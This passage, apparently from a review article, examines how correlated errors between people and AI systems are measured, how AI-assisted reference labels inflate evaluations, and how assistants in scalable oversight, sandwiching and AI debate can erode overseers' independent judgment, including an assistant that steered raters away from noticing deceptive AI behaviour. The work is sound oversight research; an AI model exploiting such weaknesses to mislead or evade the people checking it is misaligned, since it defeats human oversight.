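| Group E | 0 | 7 |
| Group S | 35 | about 108 |

In the last column, treating a patient is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease exceeds 25%. That chance is 20% when the AI answers "no", but 35% when the AI answers "no" and the unassisted person answered "yes". Treating these 170 patients catches 60 who have the disease, which saves 180 units, and causes 110 false alarms. A hospital that counted only correct answers would conclude that the unassisted judgments were useless, although they could prevent 60 missed diagnoses.

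*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the reverse comparison, defining the marginal value of an AI as what it adds to the information a person already has. This value can be close to zero for an expert even if the AI is accurate and would help a novice, because the expert and the AI may rely on the same evidence.

Shared evidence can also mislead people who see the AI's answer. If a doctor and an AI have read the same mistaken referral letter, they may agree because of the mistake, and the doctor may take their agreement as confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this kind of double counting and shows that a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate when the person already has a large share of the AI's evidence and does not allow for the overlap.

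### Counting shared errors

The double-fault rate, the share of items that both the person and the AI get wrong, is much easier to explain to a hospital board than added information is. It also measures a practical concern, the errors that neither will catch. The usual benchmark is the rate expected if the errors were independent, which is the person's error rate multiplied by the AI's.

Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital set a limit before its audit, for example 1.2 times the independent rate. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, multiplying the error rates of 9.5% and 7.5% gives an independent rate of 0.71%, which puts the limit at 0.86%. The observed rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. This pair fails because the interval is entirely above the limit.

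A pair that deserves to pass will usually not pass an audit of 1,000 cases either. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model with these error rates and truly independent errors would pass only 3% of the time. Independence predicts about seven double faults, but the confidence interval stays below the limit only if there are two or fewer. With 20,000 cases, the pair would pass 60% of the time, but few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for that many patients. If the interval includes the limit, Amoei and colleagues consider the audit too small and advise the hospital to check more cases or restrict the tool's use. They also recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases where an error would do serious harm, which are even rarer.

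The ratio to the independent rate is also a poor way to compare different pairs. The people in the 1,000-item example err on 30% of items and the AI on 20%, so independence predicts 60 double faults, and there are 80. That is 1.3 times the expected number, compared with 2.1 times in the audit. But the correlation between the errors is almost the same in both. For two kinds of error, it is

φ = [P(both wrong) − P(H wrong) × P(A wrong)] / (s_H × s_A)

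where each s is the standard deviation of an error indicator, √(e(1 − e)) for an error rate of e. It equals 0.11 in the 1,000-item example and 0.10 in the audit. Rare errors can coincide several times more often than expected and still be only weakly correlated.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept giving the same proportion of each answer:

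κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but not for the agreement that arises because both judges are right. If two judges work alone on items where half the answers are "yes", and their errors are independent, kappa is 0.81 when each is right 95% of the time and 0.04 when each is right 60% of the time. The difference comes only from accuracy, since neither judge influenced the other. Kappa can also be low when people and the AI agree on nearly everything. If a reviewer and an AI each flag 30 of 1,000 documents, and 10 of these are the same, they agree on 96% of documents. But kappa is only 0.31, because two judges who each flagged 3% of documents at random would agree on 94%.

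### Hard cases

People and AIs can err on the same items without any contact, because some items are difficult for both. Shared difficulty may also explain why Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are hard and 800 are easy. A person and an AI each err on 40% of the hard items and 5% of the easy ones, independently of each other within each set. Both then have an overall error rate of 12%, so an analyst who ignored difficulty would expect both to err on about 14 of the same items. They will both err on about 34, of which 32 are hard.

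In general, the double-fault rate of two judges who do not influence each other is the product of their error rates plus the covariance between each item's difficulty for one judge and its difficulty for the other. This covariance would be negative if the items people find hard were easy for the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that negatively correlated errors allow a decision-maker to combine the two sources in ways guaranteed to help. In practice, the correlation seems to be positive more often. Amoei and colleagues cite research finding that the tumours radiologists have difficulty with on screening mammograms are difficult for AI too.

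*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. The researchers used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis, and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered there. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The physicians did not see the models' answers, so all of their diagnoses were unassisted.

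The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. Zöller and colleagues correctly conclude that people and models make different kinds of errors, but their errors are far from independent. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, considerably more often than in the cases a model had missed.

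Physicians still added information the models lacked. Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, yet adding a single physician's list to any model's made the result more accurate. Pairs of models also agreed more than a model and a physician did, especially when both were wrong, so a physician was a more independent check than a second model. Zöller and colleagues caution that the gains are probably an upper bound for ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases. All five models are old by now, and a newer model that misses fewer cases leaves physicians fewer errors to catch.

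### How the overlap changes when people see the AI

A person and an AI can both get a hard item wrong without the AI influencing the person, so a high double-fault rate among assisted people is weak evidence of influence. The change in that rate from H0 to H1 is much more informative. If the experimenter fixes the AI's answers in advance and assigns the conditions at random, an increase in double faults beyond chance must come from the assistance.

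| | Unassisted | Group E | Group S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | 80 | 188 | 110 |
| Only the person wrong | 220 | 22 | 55 |
| Only the AI wrong | 120 | 12 | 90 |
| Error correlation φ | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

In Group E, the AI led people into 108 errors that they would not have made alone, compared with 30 in Group S. But the error correlation also rises sharply in Group S, even though the group's verdict adds more information than before. φ increases both when the AI corrects a mistake that only the person had made and when it spreads one of its own. In Li and colleagues' orthopedic study, the number of cases that the model and both groups of physicians diagnosed correctly rose from 16 to 27 of 40 after the physicians saw its suggestions, which is the kind of convergence that assistance is meant to produce. An analyst should therefore report the change in each cell of the table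 alongside the information added, since a rise in the correlation alone could come from corrected human mistakes or from spread AI mistakes.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the change on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as theirs. With one form of assistance, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. With the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The last row of the table follows from the published rates:

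| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| People right where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Both wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% → 28% | 23% → 29% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case, but people corrected about 40% fewer of the models' errors. The published rates imply that the error correlation between people and Sonnet rose from about 0.39 to 0.62 when people saw Sonnet's suggestions. That is about as high as the correlation between Sonnet and another AI, Gemini, which was 0.60 on the questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing.

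Shi and colleagues collected these figures in a separate online study for each condition, without randomizing people between them, so the participants may have differed. They also compared people's answers with those the models gave on their own, which were not always the ones people saw. Two errors they caught in their own data show how easily this kind of comparison can go wrong. On one dataset, answers from an earlier study were included by mistake in the unassisted condition, giving it about seven people per question instead of three. A vote among seven is more accurate, so assistance looked worse than it was. On another, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting but almost none of those given with Gemini's help. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help.

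## When the reference answers were themselves made with AI help

Almost every measure so far, from the four-cell table to the double-fault rate, depends on knowing Y. On most items Y comes from people, and many of them now work with AI suggestions too. If they saw the output of the AI under evaluation before deciding, agreement with Y is partly agreement with that AI.

The 1,000-item example, in which the AI is right on 800 items, shows how much this can distort. Suppose an analyst does not know the correct answers and uses one group's answers as the reference labels. The table gives the accuracy the analyst would then measure for the AI, and for an imaginary reviewer who gets every item right:

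| Source of the reference labels | AI | Perfect reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 80.0% | 100% |
| Unassisted people | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| Group E | 96.6% | 79.0% |
| Group S | 85.5% | 83.5% |

Of the three sets of human labels, the unassisted set contains the most mistakes and makes the AI look worse than it is, but it is the only set against which the perfect reviewer scores higher than the AI. Group S's labels are the most accurate, but the AI still scores higher than the perfect reviewer against them because it made 110 of the group's 165 mistakes too.

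Measures of independence are distorted even more. Under Group E's labels, only 34 of the AI's answers count as errors, and 22 of those were actually right. The labels also count 188 of the AI's 200 real errors as correct, so a reviewer who catches one of those 188 is marked wrong.

### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) defines it as using the result of the test under study as part of the evidence for the final diagnosis. The experts may give that result too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

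*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives an example. Suppose researchers test whether an X-ray of the hand predicts which broken fingers will need surgery by comparing its predictions with which patients had surgery. The surgeons looked at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so it helped produce the outcome it is supposed to predict.

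*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a related problem, diagnostic review bias. The reference is a separate examination, but the person reading it knows the result of the test under study and searches harder for disease when that result was positive. Both problems can arise when an annotator corrects pre-filled labels, because the AI's label is the starting point for the reference label and also affects where the annotator looks.

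### The same excerpts with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the size of the effect with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators labelled 200 excerpts from recorded conversations in New York about vaccines and life during the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose from 20 labels, such as whether the speaker mentioned family and friends as a factor in health decisions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

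A control group worked from the excerpts alone. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, each presented in a different way: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or answers already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain list condition twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and once with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, which had their own set of 41 labels.

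In New York, the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also gave rose steeply once they could see the suggestions:

| Annotators who gave the suggested label | Control group | Groups shown GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Llama's suggestions were somewhat less persuasive. At least three of five annotators gave 65% of them.

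To see what this does to an evaluation, Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against the majority labels with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as in the study of sleep scorers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose an AI gives a label to 20 excerpts, and unassisted people give it to 10, of which 8 are among the AI's 20. Precision is 40% (8 of 20), recall is 80% (8 of 10) and F1 is 0.53. If people who have seen the AI's suggestions give the label to 18 excerpts, 16 of them among the AI's 20, F1 rises to 0.84 even though the AI's labels have not changed.

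In the experiment, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the control group's labels. Each model averaged 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions as a plain list. A developer would therefore have judged GPT-4 a fairly good annotator using the assisted labels, but a poor one using the unassisted labels. The increase varied a lot between labels. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for trust in community organisations but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic.

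GPT-4's suggestions also changed how common some motivations appeared to be. In the control group's labels, only 4 of the 200 excerpts mentioned data as a reason for a health decision, making it the rarest personal motivation. With the suggestions shown in a plain list, the count was 19, tied with the wish to get back to normal.

Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, spending between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. The assisted groups had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the increase. They reported understanding the task better and being more confident in their answers. Their failure rate on questions that tested basic understanding was about the same as the control group's, so they were probably still reading the excerpts. But those questions used excerpts on which nearly everyone agrees, and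 people are more likely to defer to the AI on ambiguous ones.

### Agreement among annotators

Researchers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign that the labels are reliable. This is reasonable when the annotators work separately, because people who answer carelessly or read the instructions differently tend to disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the annotators see the same AI suggestion, since they may agree only because they followed it.

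Suppose five annotators and an AI are each right on 70% of yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. Any two annotators agree on 58% of items, and the majority answer of the five is right on 84%. Now let each annotator copy the AI on a random 60% of items. Each is still right 70% of the time, but agreement between any two rises to 73% while the accuracy of the majority answer falls to 73%. A majority vote works because people make different mistakes, and annotators who copy the same AI often make the same ones.

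Agreement can also rise for a good reason, for example because a suggestion reminds all five annotators of a label they would have overlooked. Researchers cannot tell the reason from the rise alone. To use agreement as evidence of quality, they have to measure it among annotators who saw no suggestions, or at least not the same ones.

### What linguists learned from pre-tagged text

Annotators were correcting machines' labels long before language models. For the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text, they marked the part of speech of every word by correcting the output of an automatic tagger. A 1993 experiment by the project's founders seemed to justify this, because tagging from scratch took twice as long as correcting the tagger's output, led to twice as much disagreement and produced about 50% more errors. Many later projects worked the same way, and the Treebank became the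 standard test for new taggers and parsers.

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, looked at how the quality of the tagger matters. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences from the Treebank by hand. Later they tagged the same sentences again by correcting a tagger, which was 96.4% accurate for half of the sentences and 81.6% accurate for the other half. The table gives their accuracy against the Treebank's own tags:

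| | By hand | Correcting the tagger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker annotator, good tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker annotator, poor tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Stronger annotator, good tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Stronger annotator, poor tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |

The weaker annotator did better with the good tagger, and the stronger annotator did worse with the poor one. The samples are small (the last drop amounts to about 12 words), and the weaker annotator may have improved partly through practice. The change in the kind of mistake is better evidence of the tagger's influence. The stronger annotator's errors were scattered when tagging by hand but became systematic with the good tagger. For example, the annotator marked past participles as adjectives, which was also a common error of the tagger's. Agreement between the two annotators, corrected for chance, rose from 0.95 to 0.98 with the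 good tagger.

The Treebank's tags are a doubtful reference for this comparison because annotators made them by correcting a tagger's output. Fort and Sagot noticed that some of the tags the stronger annotator assigned by hand were better than the Treebank's.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, avoided this by making three new sets of reference labels for the same 360 sentences. The task was to mark, for each word, which other word it depends on and how. For one set, a trained student annotated each sentence from scratch and a second student reviewed the result. For the other two, students reviewed the output of one of two parsing programs, Turbo and RBG, without knowing where it came from. Both programs were then scored on all three sets:

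| Reference labels | Turbo | RBG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made by people from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs scored equally well on the first set of labels, but each clearly outscored the other on the set made from its own output. Someone using either of those later sets to choose between the programs would pick the one the annotators had started from. Each program also scored two to three points higher on labels made from the other's output than on the first set, presumably because the two have similar tendencies.

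These gains could be legitimate, since a program may point out something a person would have missed. Berzak and colleagues therefore had another student choose between the labels where the sets differed, without knowing which set each label came from. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the two programs gave, the handmade label was preferred in 74% to 85% of cases, so those approvals were mostly mistakes. When both programs had given the approved answer, the handmade label was preferred in only 52% to 58% of cases. Two people had worked on the handmade set instead of one, which may account for part of the preference.

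The effect also appears with experts. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which four policy specialists assigned topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44% when they worked alone to 71% when they saw its suggestions, and its recall rose from 58% to 80%. Average kappa between expert and model rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though for one expert it rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. Unlike the crowd workers in New York, the experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. The averages are rough because the study had only four experts and four interviews, but agreement with GPT-4 rose for every expert.

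### Correction or conformity

A shift towards the AI is welcome if the AI was right. Someone who has to check an excerpt against 20 labels will overlook some, and Gao and colleagues found a model useful for catching such omissions. Part of the rise from 40% to over 80% in New York may reflect corrections of this kind.

Some of GPT-4's suggested labels are probably wrong. In one excerpt, a speaker praises a place called Phipps because it has activities for children and because "You come, you get jobs". GPT-4 suggested the label "Employers", but the instructions reserve that label for speakers who mention their workplace as a factor in a health decision, and this speaker mentions no health decision.

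A model may also consistently understand a label differently from people. GPT-4's F1 score for "Health Education & Support" was 0.20 against the control group's labels and 0.76 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that these annotators adopted the model's interpretation of the label. If so, it would be hard to call any particular excerpt's label wrong, but the count would no longer measure what the people who wrote the label meant.

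Some questions have no single right answer. Suppose 55 of 100 readers find a comment offensive when they read it without AI help, and 85 say so after an AI suggests "offensive". The majority label is the same, but readers now appear much less divided than they are. If the aim is to describe what people think, their unassisted answers are the truth, and every answer the AI changed is an error, even if the AI's opinion is sensible.

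AI help can narrow the list of topics before labelling begins, and measuring labelling accuracy cannot reveal which topics were left out. In an earlier stage of the study by Choi and colleagues, the same four experts drew up the list of topics. The two who had GPT-4's suggestions settled on 12 topics, and the two who did not settled on 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though few passages mentioned it.

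### Evidence from outside the assisted labels

To tell whether people who follow an AI are correcting their mistakes or just conforming, researchers need reference answers that the AI did not influence. The obvious source is an expert panel that never sees the AI's output. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 medical studies that used panels, and only 53 reported whether the panel had seen all the results. In 32 of those 53, the researchers withheld some results, and in 23 of the 32 they withheld those of the test under study. Under *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a 2026 guideline, researchers should state whether the people who set the reference knew the AI's output.

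Besides taking experts' time, blinding a panel to an informative test will lead it to misdiagnose more patients. A staged panel avoids the choice between blinding and accuracy by deciding twice. In *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, experts first decide, without the findings under study, whether a patient has heart failure, then see some of these findings and say whether they would change their decision. This is the record-first procedure applied to the reference standard. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a large comparison of two kinds of scan, rejected staged panels as too demanding at that scale.

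A blind panel can still share the AI's errors if it looks at the same evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the AI had analysed. Nothing suggested that these readers had seen the AI's output, so this was not incorporation bias. But in one series of cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination. An AI that finds 90% of what such readers find, and rarely flags anything else, would detect about 26% of the real lesions.

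In one study, a family of commercial AI products detected 92.3% of the lesions that two readers had marked on the same X-rays. In another, it detected 47.9% of the lesions that specialists had found on three-dimensional scans without knowing the AI's results. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the difference in reference standards may not explain the whole gap.

Later events can supply evidence that nobody had at the time. In *Diagnostic accuracy of whole-body MRI versus standard imaging pathways for metastatic disease*, panels used 12 months of follow-up to help judge how far a patient's lung cancer had spread, since a suspicious spot might grow or respond to treatment in that time. Follow-up made the panels less dependent on the original scans, but they still saw them. Follow-up is also slow, some patients drop out, and no later outcome could settle a judgment about a theme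 in a conversation.

Researchers can avoid the wait by using items whose correct answers are known from the start. Beck and colleagues knew the correct figure in every table they showed, and a researcher could write excerpts that plainly do or do not fit a label. The drawback is that such items are clearer than the ones on which annotators are likely to defer to the AI.

For interpretive labels, checking reasons may be more useful. Annotators mark the words that support each label, and a second person, who does not know which labels the AI suggested, compares those words with the instructions. This check would have rejected "Employers" for the Phipps excerpt. It finds wrong labels but not missing ones. Dietz's *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a prototype that makes marking part of the annotation process. Experts highlight the important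 passages in AI-written answers, shown in random order without the systems' names, before a language model helps them phrase their criteria. This takes more effort than approving a list, and the passages shown can still influence what the experts think of.

### Checking only the disagreements

A cheaper procedure, similar to the one Gao and colleagues used, is to collect unassisted labels and have an expert review only the items on which the person and the AI differ. This improves the labels but still overstates the AI's accuracy. In the 1,000-item example, an expert who settled all 340 disagreements correctly would raise the share of correct labels from 70% to 92%. The 80 items that both got wrong would stay wrong because the expert never reviewed them. They would be counted as correct answers by the AI, so its measured accuracy would be 88% instead of 80%. The expert should therefore also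 review a random sample of the agreements. A sample of 100 would contain about 12 shared errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many remain in the rest.

Berzak and colleagues propose instead that people review machine labels where several programs agree and annotate the rest from scratch. This suited their two parsers, but it is riskier with language models, which may agree because they learned the same mistake.

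### Correcting estimates with a blind sample

An organisation that already has thousands of assisted labels need not throw them away. It can draw a random sample of the items, have people label them again without the AI, and use the difference to correct its estimates:

corrected estimate = estimate from all assisted labels + (estimate from blind labels − estimate from assisted labels, both on the sample)

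Suppose an AI agrees with 90% of the assisted labels on 10,000 items. On a random 500 of these items, it agrees with 91% of the assisted labels and 78% of the blind ones. The corrected agreement rate is 90 + (78 − 91), or 77%.

The assisted labels improve the estimate most when the AI had little influence on them. If switching to blind labels turns agreement into disagreement on 15% of items and disagreement into agreement on 2%, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 500 blind labels alone would give 1.9, so the other 9,500 items add almost no precision. If the shares are 4% and 1%, the standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 1.5 from the blind labels alone. Nobody can know how much the AI influenced the labels before collecting the blind sample.

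Errors in the blind labels also carry over into the correction. In the 1,000-item example, unassisted people would put the AI's accuracy at 66%, when it is actually 80%. The blind sample should therefore have better annotators, or more of them per item, than the rest of the data. At the pace of the New York control group, five people labelling 500 excerpts would need about 38 hours in total. The correction improves only the estimate, so a model trained on the 10,000 labels would still learn any bias the AI had introduced into them.

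*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a blind sample to check whether a language model had influenced its annotators. Two pathologists recorded details such as tumour stage from 893 surgical pathology reports, 694 of which described cancer operations, with the model's answers already filled in. They also annotated 196 of the reports without the model's answers. Kappa differed between the two conditions by only 0.015 on average, and Chow and colleagues concluded that the model had not systematically anchored the pathologists. That is plausible for facts stated in a report, which leave less to interpretation than the themes of a conversation. But the same two pathologists worked in both conditions and may have remembered some cases, and an average over 41 kinds of detail could hide a few on which they did defer to the model.

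## Measuring independence when people oversee AI systems

The pathologists who checked a language model's answers could compare them with the written reports. People who oversee AI systems often have nothing so definite to use. They judge whether a chatbot's claims are true, whether its code is safe or whether it is deceiving its user, and developers use these judgments to train, test and monitor their systems. As the outputs become longer and harder to check, some developers give the overseers an AI assistant. Research on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors is called scalable or amplified oversight.

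### Two AIs instead of one

In assisted oversight, a person judges an AI system's output with help from an assistant, whose opinion is A. The output is the item being judged, so an experimenter cannot hide it from the person. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that overseers may believe a system simply because it is usually right. A verdict given without the assistant can therefore still depend on the system.

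The assistant may also share the system's blind spots, especially if both learned from similar data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses software that AI models write, defend and test, and proposes a ratio for measuring the overlap between a system and whoever checks it:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the system's own errors that the checker misses / share of independently planted errors that the checker misses

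A ratio of 1 indicates independent failures. A checker that misses 50% of the system's own errors but only 20% of errors planted by someone else has a ratio of 2.5. Buying the assistant from another company doesn't guarantee a ratio near 1, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. The ratio will also be high if the planted errors are easier to spot, so both sets of errors should be about equally hard to spot. Ghanem treats the idea that models in all three roles fail together as a hypothesis, because existing measurements cover only pairs.

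Even this ratio requires a list of the system's errors, which often doesn't exist because nobody knows the correct answers. Overseers may also be much less accurate than the AI, which most radiologists in the earlier studies were not. In that case, most of their disagreements with the AI are their own mistakes, and trusting their own judgment more will usually make them less accurate.

### Testing overseers on questions with known answers

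Researchers usually work around the lack of known correct answers by choosing questions that experts have already answered and giving them to people who can't answer them reliably. These people stand in for the future overseers of systems more capable than any person, but experimenters can check their answers against the experts' answers. The design is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

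This design depends on a supply of questions that experts can answer and the AI often gets wrong. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty existing test sets and looked for ones on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected sets most often because the model did too well. It scored about 96% on two of them, including one about finding backdoors hidden in code. Without this selection, people would have few errors to catch, but because of it the results probably overstate how often people could correct the same AI in ordinary use. The design also cannot include questions that nobody can answer yet, which are the ones that motivate the research.

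### How often people could correct the AI

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* applied this approach to 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception. More than 420 crowdworkers answered them, three to five per question. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They dropped 300 questions that were too easy for the model, used 40% of the rest to tune their methods and tested them on the remaining 952.

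On those 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the unassisted people was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 78%. The best practical rule, which used the people's answer when the model's confidence was low and theirs was high, scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small gain, hardly better than the 5% chance of finding a gain when there is none.

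The people had not seen the model's answers, yet their errors overlapped considerably with the model's. If the 8.9% holds for the test questions, people were right on about 60% of the questions the model got right and 29% of those it got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent. The rule also had little useful information, because on the deception questions the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

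The researchers then tested whether assistance helped on the questions where the model was least confident, 122 of which were in the test portion. People in this condition saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the overall gain therefore came from the 38% of questions that the model got right. The accuracy of the majority answer rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

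The researchers interpret the uneven gains as over-reliance. That seems too strong, because over-reliance usually makes people do worse on the model's errors than they did alone, and these people did no worse. The second suggestion may have been right on some of these questions, although the researchers noticed that people tended to fix on the first and discount the second. Still, the result gives little reason to think the assistance helped people recognise when the model was wrong.

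In another form of assistance, the model split each question into smaller ones, people answered those it was unsure of, and the model combined the answers. On the 17 deception questions in this test, the majority answer from unassisted people was right on nine, while the combined answers were right on none. The model's smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. An assistant can evidently keep people from using what they know by directing their attention to the wrong questions, even without suggesting a wrong verdict.

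The participants were laypeople, and specialists might have added more on the science questions. A stronger model would have left fewer errors to correct. GPT-5-mini may have been trained on some of the questions, since most came from public test sets. With only 122 questions, the results for individual subjects are very rough.

The larger study by Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement. Unassisted people were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so always choosing the right one would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the researchers could not find a reliable way to choose, despite trying 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure and answer source. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, it did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better source for every question.

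That study suggests how people come to share an AI's errors. Sonnet's candidate answers appeared in random order, and participants did not know which one it favoured. On one deception test, when the favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of those who chose a candidate chose the right one, compared with at least a third if they had picked at random. The favourite must have appealed to people for some of the same reasons that Sonnet favoured it, or because it came with a better explanation. Hiding an AI's preference is therefore not enough to keep people's judgments independent of the AI.

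### Evidence without a verdict

The most encouraging results come from the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI that searched the web was right about 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right about 71.3% and the AI about 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

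Nine groups of raters then judged the difficult sentences while seeing different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth group worked unassisted. On the 280 sentences, only showing raters search results and evidence without a verdict raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on about 85% of the sentences that the AI got right, more than any other group, but they over-relied on the AI when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better than that of unassisted raters.

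Two displays avoided over-reliance but weren't useful. One showed only the search results, and the other gave an argument for each verdict. Neither changed accuracy noticeably, whether the AI was right or wrong. Raters may have ignored them, particularly the second, which had twice as much text as the next longest display. A study that looked only at the AI's errors would have counted both displays as successes at preserving independence, even though an assistant that people ignore doesn't help them.

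With the evidence display and more raters per sentence, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this rise, since these raters could have taken part in the earlier rounds. By a later round, individual unassisted raters' accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those working alone. A form of assistance that passes a test when people are new to a task may therefore harm their judgment a few months later. The combined figures are also probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

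### Debates between AIs

In an AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. The participants judged claims about the disease before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, while consultancy made the sceptics more accurate and the others less accurate.

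The published percentages show how people responded to the single adviser:

| Adviser argued for | First verdict | Sessions | Right afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | Right | 135 | 121 |
| The right answer | Wrong | 83 | 62 |
| The wrong answer | Right | 140 | 69 |
| The wrong answer | Wrong | 90 | 17 |

When the adviser disagreed with people's first verdict, they switched to its answer 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. This difference shows that they weren't just echoing the adviser, but their final verdicts were right in only 37% of the sessions where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 84% of the other sessions.

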